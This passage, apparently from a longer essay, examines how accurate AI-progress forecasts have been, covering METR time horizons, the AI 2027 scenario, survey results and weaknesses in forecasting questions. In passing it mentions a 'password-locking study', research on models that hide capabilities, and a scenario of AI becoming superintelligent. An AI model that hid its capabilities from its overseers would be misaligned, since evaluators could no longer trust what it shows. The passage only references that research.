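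The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 was clearly too low, because the question counts the best score and GPT-5.2 has already scored 33%. It is less clear how badly they misjudged AI's programming ability, because, as a reader pointed out, the set had only 15 problems. The forecast amounts to about two problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, a score with a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points. The leading models at the time of the survey had solved one problem each, but three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before.

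In April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was then about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Less than three weeks later, on 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which meant that most of the growth expected for the year had happened before the survey closed.

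The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, or ten months at METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months, so the experts' date implies a sharp slowdown. In 2022, by contrast, superforecasters expected slower AI progress than specialists did.

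Even people who follow the measurements closely have misjudged the pace of AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews predictions its author made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast for the 50% time horizon at the end of the year already seemed clearly too conservative.

### AI 2027 and other forecasts that were too fast

AI 2027, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known forecast to have predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In the scenario, AI learns to do all the programming at a leading company and then becomes superintelligent, both within 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions had been about 65% as fast as forecast. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about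 18 months.

One of the scenario's clearest misses was on SWE-bench Verified, where it predicted the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score reached only 74.5%. The leading company's value also rose more slowly than predicted. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion the scenario predicted.

The 65% figure depends on how the results are combined. The AI Futures Project averaged the predictions within each category, then averaged the categories. A simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which it considered less important than what AI could do with it. That choice is reasonable, but the project was grading its own work. It had also published a graph of time horizons with an error in it. Actual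 progress was at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but 104% of the pace in a corrected version.

*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) later put the pace at 70% to 90%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, settled on about 75%. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up, because the new calculation left out the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the SWE-bench miss, and the predictions for computing power in late 2025. The largest error was now about public opinion. A survey showed no rise in concern about AI, although the writers thought people had become much more aware of it.

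A scenario also differs from a forecast with probabilities, and it can't be given a Brier score. Eli Lifland, another of the writers, gave 2030 as his median date for an AI that could replace the best programmers, about three years later than in AI 2027. He therefore expected slower progress than the scenario describes.

In a stronger criticism, Naam estimates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those AI can handle in the company records he examined. But he acknowledges that the writers used METR's definition of task length and had warned that real work might be very different. Much of the gap comes from the choice of measure, but someone who ignored the warning would greatly overestimate how much work a company could hand over to AI.

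Forecasters on Metaculus have also at times moved their median date for "weakly general AI" later. These revisions do not yet show that the earlier forecasts were wrong. Even if the original date passes without such a system, that is only weak evidence of a mistake, because a median date means a 50% chance that the event will come later.

### Do forecasters underestimate tests and overestimate practical effects?

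Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined the accuracy of forecasts on 69 resolved questions from a tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. Their economic forecasts were slightly too high, but the difference could have been chance. Across all the questions, there was no bias in either direction.

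That result seems to fit the idea that AI improves surprisingly fast on tests while its effects on the world lag behind, but Prieto saw several problems with this reading. One set of questions about computing power mostly covered supercomputers that scientists use for simulations, and the number of papers over six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Neither provides much evidence of AI's practical effects. Most of the questions also closed before or shortly after the release of ChatGPT, so they provide little evidence about forecasts for the products that followed.

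Forecasters in the AI Digest survey expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers, who gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion when $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. But many participants predicted that revenue would double or triple, and even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The same forecasters overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

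At least two forecasts of how much AI would help individual people were too high. The programmers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them 24% of their time, but it apparently slowed them down. Hong and colleagues planned their biology trial assuming that about 40% of novices with language models would succeed, but only 5% did. These results are compatible with rapid revenue growth, because customers may pay for a product that helps with other tasks, or that they wrongly believe is helping.

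There is good evidence that forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected too little progress on language and mathematics benchmarks, but much less evidence that this bias is permanent. MATH and MMLU appear in both Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament, so the two studies partly measured the same surprise. The forecasts for 2025 erred in both directions, while the LEAP forecasts were again too low. The results on practical effects are too few and too mixed to show a general tendency. The revenue forecast was too low, for example, so automatically lowering every economic forecast would have made it worse.

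### Who expected Anthropic's acceleration?

METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which surprised many specialists. Zvi reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, the lead author of the password-locking study, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's estimate ranges from 1.3 to 3 times.

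Zvi says he was not surprised, and argues that the signs were already public. Six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speedup at 1.5 times or more. He may have judged the evidence better than the specialists did, but results often seem obvious in hindsight. Greenblatt's range is more useful because readers can compare it with the outcome.

The comparison is still rough because METR estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving from all causes, and a forecast of AI's contribution alone should be lower. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders also can't tell whether the specialists underestimated the acceleration or METR overestimated it. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Zvi considers METR's result several months ahead of that scenario, but these two figures also don't measure quite the same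 thing.

### What weakens a recorded forecast

A forecast with a date and a number makes it hard for people to revise their expectations later. It is hard to call gold at the Mathematical Olympiad inevitable after forecasting that it was very unlikely, or to claim to have expected the actual score of 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified after forecasting 85%. But the usefulness of this record depends on how good the forecasting questions were.

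LEAP's question about the overall pace of AI progress up to 2030 offered three scenarios. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s ...* (2025), even the slowest described something close to artificial general intelligence, so people who expected much less had no suitable answer. The question also asked what share of the panel would later choose each scenario, which is different from asking how likely each scenario was. Someone certain that progress would be slow should still have put 20% on the faster scenarios if they expected 20% of the panel to choose them. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute corrected its report after critics pointed out the confusion.

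Even a question that sounds precise can be ambiguous. *Hurtling through 2026* describes its author's prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. When AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she thought the prediction had failed, but when she checked, the answer was less clear.

Benchmark scores are harder to forecast, and the forecasts harder to judge, when a benchmark is nearly solved or keeps changing. If the best score is already 95%, a forecast of 96% can be at most four points too low, however much the models improve. Some AI Digest participants predicted RE-Bench scores above about 1.8, which seems to be the highest possible average. A July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so participants had made their forecasts for a partly different test.

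Forecasters who share the same assumptions can all be wrong, and averaging their answers won't correct the error. On Cybench, many forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because they might attract scrutiny. About half of the AI Digest participants thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would end extremely badly. Their views are therefore not typical of AI researchers or the public. However, those who expected such machines sooner did not forecast the benchmark results significantly more or less accurately than the rest.

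Incentives also affect forecasts. Hypermind typically pays forecasters according to a rule that rewards honest probabilities. A contest that pays only the winner would encourage people to exaggerate, because an extreme forecast that happens to be right is more likely to come first. Confidentiality can also keep insiders from forecasting. One participant in the 2022 tournament skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Using that result would have made his forecast more accurate but broken his confidentiality obligations to OpenAI.

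Forecasts can also be accurate but of little use. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) objects that forecasters have mostly answered questions meant to build a general picture of the field, such as how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030. He contrasts these with forecasts that inform a decision, as when someone considering starting a company estimates its earnings and compares them with a salary. For an AI developer, a comparable question would be whether its next model will pass a particular hacking test before a new safeguard is ready. The answer would affect when to release the model, and the developer would soon learn whether the forecast had been too high or too low.
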